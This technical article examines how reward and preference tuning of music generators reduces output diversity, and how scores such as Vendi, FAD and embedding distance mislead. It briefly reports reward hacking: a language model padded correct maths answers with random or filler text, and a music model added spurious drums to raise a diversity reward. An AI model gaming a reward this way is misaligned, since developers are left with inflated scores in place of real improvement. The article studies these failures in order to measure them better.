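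The extra reward escapes a limitation of the standard objective, which scores each output on its own with a fixed reward. A perfect discriminator would output $D = p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{model}})$, and the extra reward would then be

$$\ln\Big(1 + \frac{p_{\text{real}}}{p_{\text{model}}}\Big).$$

With a perfect discriminator, a progression the model plays ten times as often as real musicians do would get a reward of about 0.1, while one it plays a tenth as often would get 2.4. The reward for anything falls as soon as the generator overuses it. The real discriminator is far from perfect, and the team had to slow its training to keep it from getting too far ahead of the generator.

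The table gives Vendi scores for chord sequences in four settings. The first uses melodies from the test set, and the second uses melodies from a collection outside the chord models' training data. In the third, a second model plays the melody and reacts to the chords. In the fourth, twelve experienced musicians played.

| Model | Test melodies | Unfamiliar melodies | Melody model | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
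| Base model | 29.5 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| ReaLchords, retrained | 21.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 20.8 | 8.0 | 5.7 | – |
| GAPT | 26.6 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Real chords | 27.9 | 11.0 | – | – |

Tuning without the discriminator lowered the score by 29% on the test melodies and by 51% on the unfamiliar ones, even though the objective included a small KL penalty and a small entropy bonus. With the discriminator, the scores came close to those of real chords, and the generated chords fitted the test melodies slightly better than without it. Repeating the test-set experiment with three random seeds gave 20.9 without the discriminator (standard deviation 1.1) and 25.5 with it (standard deviation 1.5). Switching to a form of GRPO gave 16.9 without it and 26.6 with it, so neither the drop nor the recovery depends on one training algorithm.

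The Vendi score is computed with the chord encoder of one of the reward models, which could bias it, but this probably doesn't explain the drop. The reward pulls each chord sequence towards the embedding of its own melody, and the melodies differ, so it doesn't pull all the chords towards the same point.

The team also counted the different notes in each chord, which requires no encoder, to check that no model was raising its harmony score with crowded chords. Real chords in the test set averaged 3.28 different notes, compared with 3.22 for the base model, 3.18 for GAPT and 3.00 for the version tuned without the discriminator. The 3.00 average suggests that this last version had nearly stopped using anything but three-note chords.

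None of these figures measures diversity among outputs for the same prompt. In the first two settings, each melody gets one accompaniment, so the score reflects the total spread across all melodies. In the third, the melody model responds to the generated chords, so dull chords may also lead to dull melodies, which would lower the score further.

The sessions with musicians better reflect what a user would notice. Each musician did the same three tasks with the base model, ReaLchords and GAPT: play a set melody, change key halfway, and improvise. The team cut the sessions into overlapping windows and computed one Vendi score for all of a system's windows, so the score combines variety within a session with differences between musicians. ReaLchords scored 22% below the base model, a smaller loss than in the simulations, and GAPT scored 5% below. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept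 returning to the same two chords. Musicians also rated GAPT significantly higher than ReaLchords for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. They weren't asked to rate variety, so the link between their ratings and the Vendi scores is the team's interpretation, though a reasonable one.

### Audio models, where FAD rises

The evidence is thinner for generators that produce audio. For MusicRL, Cideron and colleagues balanced quality and diversity by ear and compared only single clips, so their results don't show whether tuning made the clips more alike. Their later figures on guidance don't show this either, because they come from a model that had already been tuned.

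*MR-FlowDPO* more recently tuned a 400-million-parameter audio model on three automatic rewards: the CLAP similarity between clip and prompt, a predicted score for production quality, and a score meant to capture musical coherence. The base model generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. In each training pair, one clip scored clearly higher than the other on one reward and also higher on the other two. The table shows FAD on 1,000 held-out instrumental tracks. The second row comes from a separate experiment with pairs that people had judged.

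| Version | Predicted production quality | FAD |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.58 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 pairs judged by people | 7.80 | 0.82 |
| Reward for prompt fit | 7.80 | 1.04 |
| Rewards for prompt fit and production quality | 8.33 | 1.99 |
| All three rewards | 8.26 | 1.76 |

FAD rises when outputs become less varied, but also when the sound merely shifts, as in the earlier example where the reward was $x$. The rise from 0.78 to 1.76 or 1.99 therefore doesn't establish collapse, though the tuned models may well be less varied.

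Results on MusicCaps make a shift in sound more plausible. The base model had a FAD of 2.70 there, and the tuned model had 6.47. The method includes target scores in the prompt and sets them exceptionally high at generation time. A model trained with target scores in its prompts but without preference tuning had an even higher FAD of 8.73. Since many MusicCaps recordings sound poor, prompting for excellent sound could explain much of the rise.

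An unchanged FAD would not show that variety was preserved either. When the project dropped the rule that the better clip must score higher on all three rewards, production quality still rose to 7.99 and FAD stayed at 0.76. FAD could have stayed the same because a loss of variety offset an improvement in sound.

The results include no measure of how much clips differ from one another. The closest is a measure of rhythmic stability, the standard deviation of tempo across successive 3.3-second windows within each clip, which fell from 7.77 to 6.00 beats per minute. This reduction in variation within clips was intended, since an unsteady tempo is usually a fault. A set of songs with steady but different tempos would also score very well, because the measure does not compare clips.

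The third reward measures how confidently HuBERT, an encoder the team retrained on music, assigns each moment of a clip to one of 1,024 typical sounds. The team describes this as a kind of likelihood. Very high values went with silence and noise, so the team excluded them from the training pairs. This is a milder version of the reward for predictability that led the chord model to repeat one chord. FAD fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.76, when the team added the third reward, though such a reward probably has some effect on variety.

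### Picking the best of 32 clips

The best evidence against collapse comes from *TuneJury*, which tests its preference model partly by selection instead of tuning. A generator makes $N$ clips for a prompt, and the preference model keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged but shifts the clips a user hears in the same direction as tuning would.

The experiment used four music generators and 100 prompts from Song Describer. For two of the generators, MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), a cluster-based measure of distance from real music, first fell and then rose as the number of options to choose from grew.

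| Clips to choose from | MAD, AudioLDM 2 | MAD, ACE-Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 4.96 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 3.96 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 2.36 |
| 32 | 1.25 | 2.83 |

Both generators were still closer to real music with 32 clips to choose from than with no choice. To test whether the late rise in MAD meant that the chosen clips were becoming alike, *TuneJury* computed the average cosine distance between the 100 chosen clips, using MERT embeddings. The distance rose from 0.151 to 0.209 for AudioLDM 2 (39%) and from 0.092 to 0.153 for ACE-Step (66%), and it changed by less than 10% for the two MusicGen models. *TuneJury* therefore rejects mode collapse as the explanation and attributes the rise in MAD to a drift away from the reference music.

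This is real evidence about variety across prompts, but it is not conclusive. The distances compare only a choice of 1 with a choice of 32, while MAD rose between 8 or 16 and 32, so the distance could have peaked in between and then fallen. The rise in MAD may also be noise, since each set has only 100 clips. For the medium-sized MusicGen, MAD went from 1.35 to 1.97 and then down to 1.22 as the choice grew from 1 to 4 to 32.

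The result doesn't measure variety within a prompt, because each of the 100 clips comes from a different prompt. The average distance between them estimates the total spread $T$, which can grow while the within-prompt spread $W$ shrinks. That is quite plausible here, since the chosen clips also fitted their prompts better: ACE-Step's CLAP similarity to the prompt rose from 0.139 to 0.204. Clips that follow different prompts more closely should differ more from each other.

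Outputs for a single prompt are also likely to repeat the same style. In the example with three equally common styles, the chance that none of 32 clips belongs to the highest-scoring style is about two in a million. A user who repeated the procedure ten times for one prompt would almost certainly hear that style all ten times.

The existing clips would be enough to test this. One could split the 32 clips for each prompt into four groups of eight, keep the best clip from each group, and compare the average distance between those four clips with the average distance between four clips picked at random. If the selected clips are closer together on average, selection narrows the output for a single prompt.

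*TuneJury* also tunes a small audio generator with the same preference model. The generator makes nine clips for each of the 100 prompts, and training continues on the 90 of the 900 with the highest reward. At the highest learning rate, the average reward rose from −0.26 to 0.15 and MAD from 1.76 to 2.43. The main results for these tuned versions don't include a distance between clips, so the rise in MAD is ambiguous in the same way as a rise in FAD. Selecting clips this way could by itself narrow the range of music. If the preference model scores soft piano higher than metal, most of the 90 clips may come from the piano prompts, and the generator would then train mostly on piano.

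### Repeated outputs that training already generates

None of the measurements above compares several outputs for the same prompt before and after tuning. The clearest before-and-after figures are for chords, and the sharpest loss of diversity, in piano music, came from deliberate overtraining. One reason for the missing comparison may be that the field is young. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, screened about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio, including speech. They searched in March 2025, before most of the projects described here.

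The extra computation hardly justifies omitting diversity measurements, because these training methods already generate multiple outputs per prompt. GRPO requires a group of outputs for each prompt. *MR-FlowDPO* began with 16 clips per prompt from the base model, so a before-and-after comparison would only require generating clips from the tuned model for a few hundred of those prompts.

In a run like that of Jonason and colleagues, a developer could log the average distance within each group of eight alongside the reward. Each group has 28 pairs, and 25 steps cover 200 prompts, so comparing the first 25 steps with the last 25 would give a fairly precise estimate of the change in within-prompt diversity. This couldn't replace a proper test, because it uses training prompts and the first steps already include a little tuning. But it would let the developer see a collapse as it happened and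 stop the run.

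## Training a generator to raise its diversity score

Some developers log a diversity score during training and also reward the generator for raising it. Flaws in the score matter more when it is used this way. An encoder that is too sensitive to drums does little harm when a researcher compares two ordinary models that use drums about equally often. But training makes clips more likely whenever they raise the score, whatever the reason. If adding drums increases the distance between clips, the generator will learn to add them, especially if that is easier than writing a different melody.

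*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a language model that received one reward for correct answers to maths problems and another for responses that differed from each other. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random text. When the team scaled the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the question, the model switched to filler that was superficially related to the question. It stopped adding filler when a reward model judged the whole response instead of only the final answer.

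### Rewarding the distance between two clips

Cideron and colleagues wanted the quality that guidance brings without losing variety. They took a version of MusicLM that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further towards two goals at once.

One goal was distillation, which builds guidance into the network's weights so that the finished model needs one prediction per step instead of two. During training, the model generates a clip without guidance. Training then reduces the KL divergence at each token between the model's probabilities and those of the base model under guidance. That guidance has a strength of 3 and uses the negative prompt "Bad audio quality."

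The other goal was variety within a prompt. The model generates two clips for the same prompt, and the reward for both is the cosine distance between their embeddings. The full objective is

$$Q + \eta D,$$

where $Q$ is minus the KL divergence from the guided model, $D$ is the average distance between two clips from one prompt, and $\eta$ is the reward weight. (Cideron and colleagues call the weight β, a letter used earlier for the price of moving away from the base model.)

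Like the discriminator's reward in GAPT, this reward depends on the generator's other outputs. If the embeddings have length 1 and the clips for a prompt have mean embedding $m$, the expected reward for a clip with embedding $e$ is $1 - e\cdot m$. The expected reward is therefore highest for clips that differ most from the model's usual output for that prompt.

Suppose a model given the prompt "male choir harmony" returns a plain choir nine times out of ten and the same choir with drums once, and the encoder places the two kinds of clip at right angles. A plain clip earns an average reward of 0.1 and a clip with drums earns 0.9, so training makes drums more common. The incentive disappears when half the clips have drums, because both kinds then earn 0.5. By then the average distance has risen from 0.18 to 0.50, although the choir sings the same music as before.

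### An encoder that learned to recognize recordings

The encoder behind this reward learned from excerpts of music without any labels. Each training example combines an excerpt $a$, another excerpt $p$ from the same recording, and an excerpt $n$ from a different recording. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \alpha\big),$$

which is zero once the other recording is farther away than the matching excerpt by at least the margin $\alpha$. Training therefore pulls excerpts from one recording together and pushes different recordings apart. The network has 25 million parameters, and turns four seconds of audio into 192 numbers.

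Cideron and colleagues also added noise to the encoder's training excerpts and shifted their tempo and pitch. The noise should make hiss less likely to raise the diversity score. But the shifts probably make the encoder less sensitive to key and tempo, so a generator would gain little reward for producing the same kind of song in a new key.

The task of recognizing recordings may also have biased the encoder toward drums. A drum pattern often runs through a whole track, so it helps identify excerpts from the same recording. An encoder that relies on drum patterns would place clips with different drum parts far apart even if they were otherwise similar.

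### Reward weights, the ceiling and averaged models

With a reward weight of 0, training only distils guidance, so any loss of variety in this run came from that and not from the preference reward. After 1,000 steps, the average distance had fallen to about 0.37, the same as for the base model with guidance.

Cideron and colleagues also trained with weights of 5, 10 and 15. Higher weights increased the distance between clips and slightly lowered automatic quality scores. At 10 and 15, the distance exceeded the base model's and approached a ceiling, the average distance between two base-model clips from different prompts.

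A score near this ceiling should be a warning, because a generator that ignored its prompts would reach it too. Fit to the prompt, measured with the music-and-text encoder MuLan, did weaken as the reward weight rose, while predicted user preference hardly changed. Cideron and colleagues conclude that the method gains diversity by giving up some fit to the text. However, CLAP similarity was 0.52 or 0.53 for all five models in the final comparison, so the size of this loss is uncertain.

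They also averaged the weights of two finished models, one trained with no diversity reward and one with a reward weight of 15:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{0} + \lambda\,\theta_{15}.$$

$\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, and $\lambda$ can be changed without more training. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, diversity rises almost linearly, while the automatic quality score stays above a straight line drawn between the two models' scores. The even average, $\lambda = 0.5$, did better than models trained with intermediate reward weights. By the automatic scores, averaging models also gave a better trade-off than changing the base model's guidance or temperature.

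### What listeners heard

Human raters evaluated five models. For diversity, a rater heard two clips from each of two models, all from the same prompt, and judged which pair was more varied. Each comparison used 50 prompts with three raters each, for a total of 150 judgments. The quality test used single clips from about 100 prompts, again with three raters each. The table gives each model's win rate against the base model, counting a tie as half a win, along with automatic scores for eight clips from each of 101 prompts. FAD here uses VGGish and MusicCaps.

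| Model | Average distance | Vendi score | Diversity win rate | Quality win rate | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.46 | 2.40 | – | – | 3.76 |
| Base model with guidance | 0.32 | 1.93 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 4.37 |
| Distilled, no diversity reward | 0.32 | 1.95 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 4.36 |
| Distilled, reward weight 15 | 0.60 | 2.91 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 6.44 |
| Even average of the two distilled models | 0.44 | 2.35 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 4.99 |

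Listeners judged the model with a reward weight of 15 more varied than the distilled model without the reward, by 108 judgments to 22 with 20 ties. But they rated it about as varied as the base model, 57 to 56 with 37 ties, although its average distance was 0.60 and the base model's was 0.46. Cideron and colleagues attribute this mismatch to reward hacking.

The averaged model is evidence that listeners can still rank two models when both sound very varied. Its distance of 0.44 is almost the same as the base model's, yet listeners found the base model more varied in 95 comparisons and the averaged model more varied in 28, with 27 ties. Linear interpolation between the base model with and without guidance matches the averaged model's win rate of 0.28 to a distance of about 0.35. We can therefore roughly estimate that the reward had inflated its score by 0.09.

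Another explanation is that the base model's artifacts made its clips sound more different to people, while the encoder had learned to ignore some of that noise. Raters judged the averaged and guided models about equal in quality, so artifacts should matter less when comparing those two. The averaged model beat the guided model on diversity by only 74 to 53, with 23 ties, even though their distances differed by 0.12. Artifacts may therefore explain part of the base model's advantage, but listeners still heard a smaller gain from the reward than the distances suggest.

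The Vendi score ranked the five models in the same order as the average distance did. Switching between them did not expose the problem because both formulas used the same encoder.

FAD was no better as a guide. It was lowest for the base model, which lost every quality comparison, and highest for the model with a reward weight of 15, which beat the base model on quality and tied with it on variety. FAD with CLAP embeddings was also lowest for the base model and highest for the model with a reward weight of 15, on both MusicCaps and Song Describer. A developer who used FAD to watch for lost diversity would have wrongly concluded that the second model was less varied than the base model.

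### The excess drums

When Cideron and colleagues listened to models trained for diversity, they found that some clips had too many background drums, which they suspect comes from a bias in the encoder. Drums sometimes appeared even for prompts such as "Opera singer" and "Male choir harmony". For "Rock song.", the same training produced a wider range of rhythms. Both results could come from the same sensitivity to drums, which improves variety when a prompt leaves the rhythm open but can also add drums where they don't belong.

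The usual test of a finished score would miss the kind of error shown by the drum example. An encoder could rank ordinary rock generators correctly despite its bias, because songs with different drumming often differ in other ways too. Training for distance can remove that correlation, since the generator can change only the drums.

Cideron and colleagues suggest making the encoder less sensitive to drums, or training one on human judgments of how similar two clips are. They also propose using separate rewards for variety in voice, key or tempo, training a model on each, and averaging the models. Separate rewards would make it clearer which property had changed, though each would still need to be checked against listeners' judgments.

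### Why token entropy was a worse guide

Researchers often use entropy per token, which measures how uncertain a token model is at each step, as a proxy for diversity. It takes little compute and requires no audio encoder. In the same comparison, guidance lowered the entropy, the embedding distance and the listeners' diversity ratings. The model with a reward weight of 15 had entropy as low as the guided model's, but listeners judged it more varied by 100 judgments to 30, with 20 ties. Cideron and colleagues conclude that their embedding distance matches listeners' judgments better than entropy does.

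Averaging entropy over tokens gives little weight to the few choices that decide which song the model plays. Suppose a model chooses among 1,000 equally likely songs with its first few tokens, and those tokens determine the rest. If a clip has 6,000 tokens, the model's entropy is $\ln(1000)/6000$, or about 0.001 per token. Another model always plays the same song but chooses among four equally likely, barely audible variations at every token. Its entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 per token.

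The evidence comes from only five related models, and the embedding distance still overstated the effect of the reward. It is fair to conclude that the embedding distance detected a large gain in variety that entropy missed.

### DRAGON's reward for a whole batch

Cideron and colleagues rewarded pairs of clips from one prompt. *DRAGON* instead rewards a whole batch of clips from different prompts, which creates the problem of deciding which clips to credit for the batch's score.

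The method generates two batches of clips from the same prompts with different noise. The better-scoring batch becomes the positive set and the other becomes the negative set. For each prompt in turn, the algorithm swaps the two clips between the sets and keeps the swap if it improves the positive set's score. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the final positive set and less likely to produce the final negative set.

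Here is an example with four prompts, in which different songs have nothing in common and the reward is the Vendi score.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive set at the start | Song A | Song A | Song B | Song C | 2.83 |
| Negative set at the start | Song D | Song A | Song A | Song A | 1.75 |
| Positive set at the end | Song D | Song A | Song B | Song C | 4 |
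| Negative set at the end | Song A | Song A | Song A | Song A | 1 |

Only the exchange for the first prompt helps. The generator then learns to prefer song D for that prompt, B for the third and C for the fourth. This adds variety across prompts, but the model could still earn the reward by returning one fixed song for each prompt. The evaluation also used one clip per prompt, so the 40.84% rise in Vendi score is a rise in total variety.

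Before computing the CLAP embeddings used for the score, the team scaled each ten-second chunk to the same peak level so that the generator could not raise the score by changing the volume alone. Using the Vendi score as the only reward still produced the distortion mentioned earlier, which is similar to the random text after a correct answer, and also lowered the clips' predicted aesthetic quality.

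The team then trained a model on two rewards, choosing the Vendi score or predicted aesthetics with equal probability at each step. Both scores rose above the base model's. But the aesthetics predictor also uses a CLAP encoder, with a small prediction layer on top, so it might not penalize damage that CLAP doesn't capture. The listening test didn't include either model trained for diversity.

That test shows how much a score can overstate a gain once it is used as a reward. The aesthetics predictor scored the model trained on it above the base model in 85.2% of comparisons, while the 21 listeners preferred that model in 60.2%. Another model, trained without the predictor, beat the base model less often on predicted score (78.3%) but about as often with listeners (61.0%).

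Image researchers have tried tighter safeguards. *GARDO* (2025) multiplies the training signal for high-quality images by a measure of how isolated they are from others, instead of adding a separate diversity bonus, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. *T-DIG* (2026) trains a system to write varied prompts for an image generator. It combines a Vendi-based reward with a threshold for fit to the original prompt, set at the average fit of ordinary samples for that prompt. A music version could set similar limits on fit and quality, preferably using encoders that the diversity reward does not use.

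### Encoders that disagree about the same model

*DRAGON* also trained models to lower their FAD, using one encoder to set the target and another to check the result. The encoders were CLAP and the generator's own autoencoder, which compresses audio into the 32-number vectors the diffusion model works on. The reference sets were an Adobe collection of licensed instrumental music and the instrumental part of Song Describer.

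The test drew 1,000 subsets of 40 clips and counted how often the trained model had a lower FAD than the base model.

| FAD used as the reward | Autoencoder, Adobe | Autoencoder, Song Describer | CLAP, Adobe | CLAP, Song Describer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Adobe | 70.5% | 58.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoder, Song Describer | 61.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CLAP, Adobe | 61.5% | 50.2% | 73.5% | 29.9% |
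| CLAP, Song Describer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.4% | 83.2% |

The model in the top row beat the base model in 70.5% of comparisons scored with the encoder it was trained on, but in only 1.0% of those scored with CLAP. The reference set also mattered. A model trained with CLAP and the Adobe collection usually did worse than the base model when scored with CLAP and Song Describer.

These percentages show the direction of a change but reveal little about its size. Both models' subsets used the same prompts, so even a small difference can appear in nearly every subset. The top row's FAD fell from 8.26 to 7.58, about 8%. Using only 40 clips per subset with CLAP's 512 dimensions also inflates FAD substantially, and this inflation tends to be greater for more varied output. Extra variety could therefore account for part of the worse result under CLAP. Even so, the table shows that an improvement with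 one encoder is not necessarily an improvement in general.

The same experiments also measured how other rewards affect diversity in generated audio, which is rarely reported. Eight models trained on per-song FAD, which compares the windows of one song with a whole reference set, lost an average of 17.7% of their CLAP Vendi score. Eight models trained on FAD for whole batches lost 3.2%. This is consistent with how the rewards work, since a per-song reward pulls every clip towards the same reference, while FAD for a batch gets worse if the clips as a group become too uniform. These losses are again in diversity across prompts, measured with one clip per prompt.

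### Variety from noise in the prompt

A developer can also try to increase variety without rewarding any score. *PADS-TAL* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, ICML 2026) changes the prompt's representation while a diffusion model is generating.

They build on CADS, a method from image generation. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and CADS replaces them with noise in the earliest steps, then gradually restores them, so each clip starts under a slightly different condition. But the noise also damages the meaning of the prompt. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) found that CADS made images more diverse but fit the prompt less well. With one generator, it found no setting that raised diversity and kept a usable fit.

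Prompts vary in length, so the encoder fills the unused positions with padding. The sampling part of *PADS-TAL* adds noise only to this padding. When Yoo and colleagues moved the noise step by step from the padding into the words, CLAP similarity dropped sharply once the noise reached the words. Their project page has pairs of clips generated from the same prompt and starting noise. These clips would normally be identical, so the differences between them come from the noise in the padding.

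The other half does require training. A new autoencoder adds information shared with the text, such as genre, to the compressed audio, and a new diffusion model learns to work in that space. This is meant to keep variations within the requested genre.

Yoo and colleagues report CLAP similarity for fit, a divergence based on PaSST for fidelity, the Vendi score for overall diversity, and recall calculated genre by genre. They compare the methods at a CLAP similarity of about 0.32, so a method can't score higher on diversity simply by following the prompt less closely. At that level, *PADS-TAL* had 15.4% more overall diversity and 71.6% more diversity within genres than CADS in the ordinary audio space, with a relatively small drop in fidelity. These gains are over CADS, which transfers poorly to music, not over the unmodified generator. The measure of diversity within genres also mixes clips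 from different prompts. According to the conference slides, listeners rated the method highest for diversity, with quality and fit preserved, but the slides give no figures.

This method does not reward the generator for its Vendi score or recall during training, so the generator cannot learn to exploit flaws in those measures. Both can still misstate its diversity. For example, outliers raise recall, and noise in the prompt might well produce a few.

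### The same score as a monitor and as a target

In the experiment by Cideron and colleagues, embedding distance detected the loss of variety from guidance and from distillation, and listeners heard both losses. It became unreliable for models trained with it as a reward. A developer can therefore use such a score to monitor a tuning run if the reward is unrelated to the score. If the score is part of the reward, the developer needs another measure to monitor diversity.

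A generator trained to raise one diversity score needs to be checked with another measure that uses a different encoder, chosen before training starts. Encoders disagree so much in DRAGON's FAD table that someone who picks the encoder afterwards can find support for almost any conclusion. Both encoders may fail to detect the trick that the generator has learned, so it is also useful to measure the share of clips with drums and run a listening test on sets of clips.

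A developer who uses a monitored diversity score to choose among training runs or sampling settings is still optimizing for it, though weakly. Suppose ten runs are equally varied, and each measured distance has a standard error of 0.02. The highest measured distance will typically be about 0.03 above the average. Measuring the chosen run again on new clips removes this error, but not a bias such as the one towards drums, because a run with more drums will score well on the new clips too.
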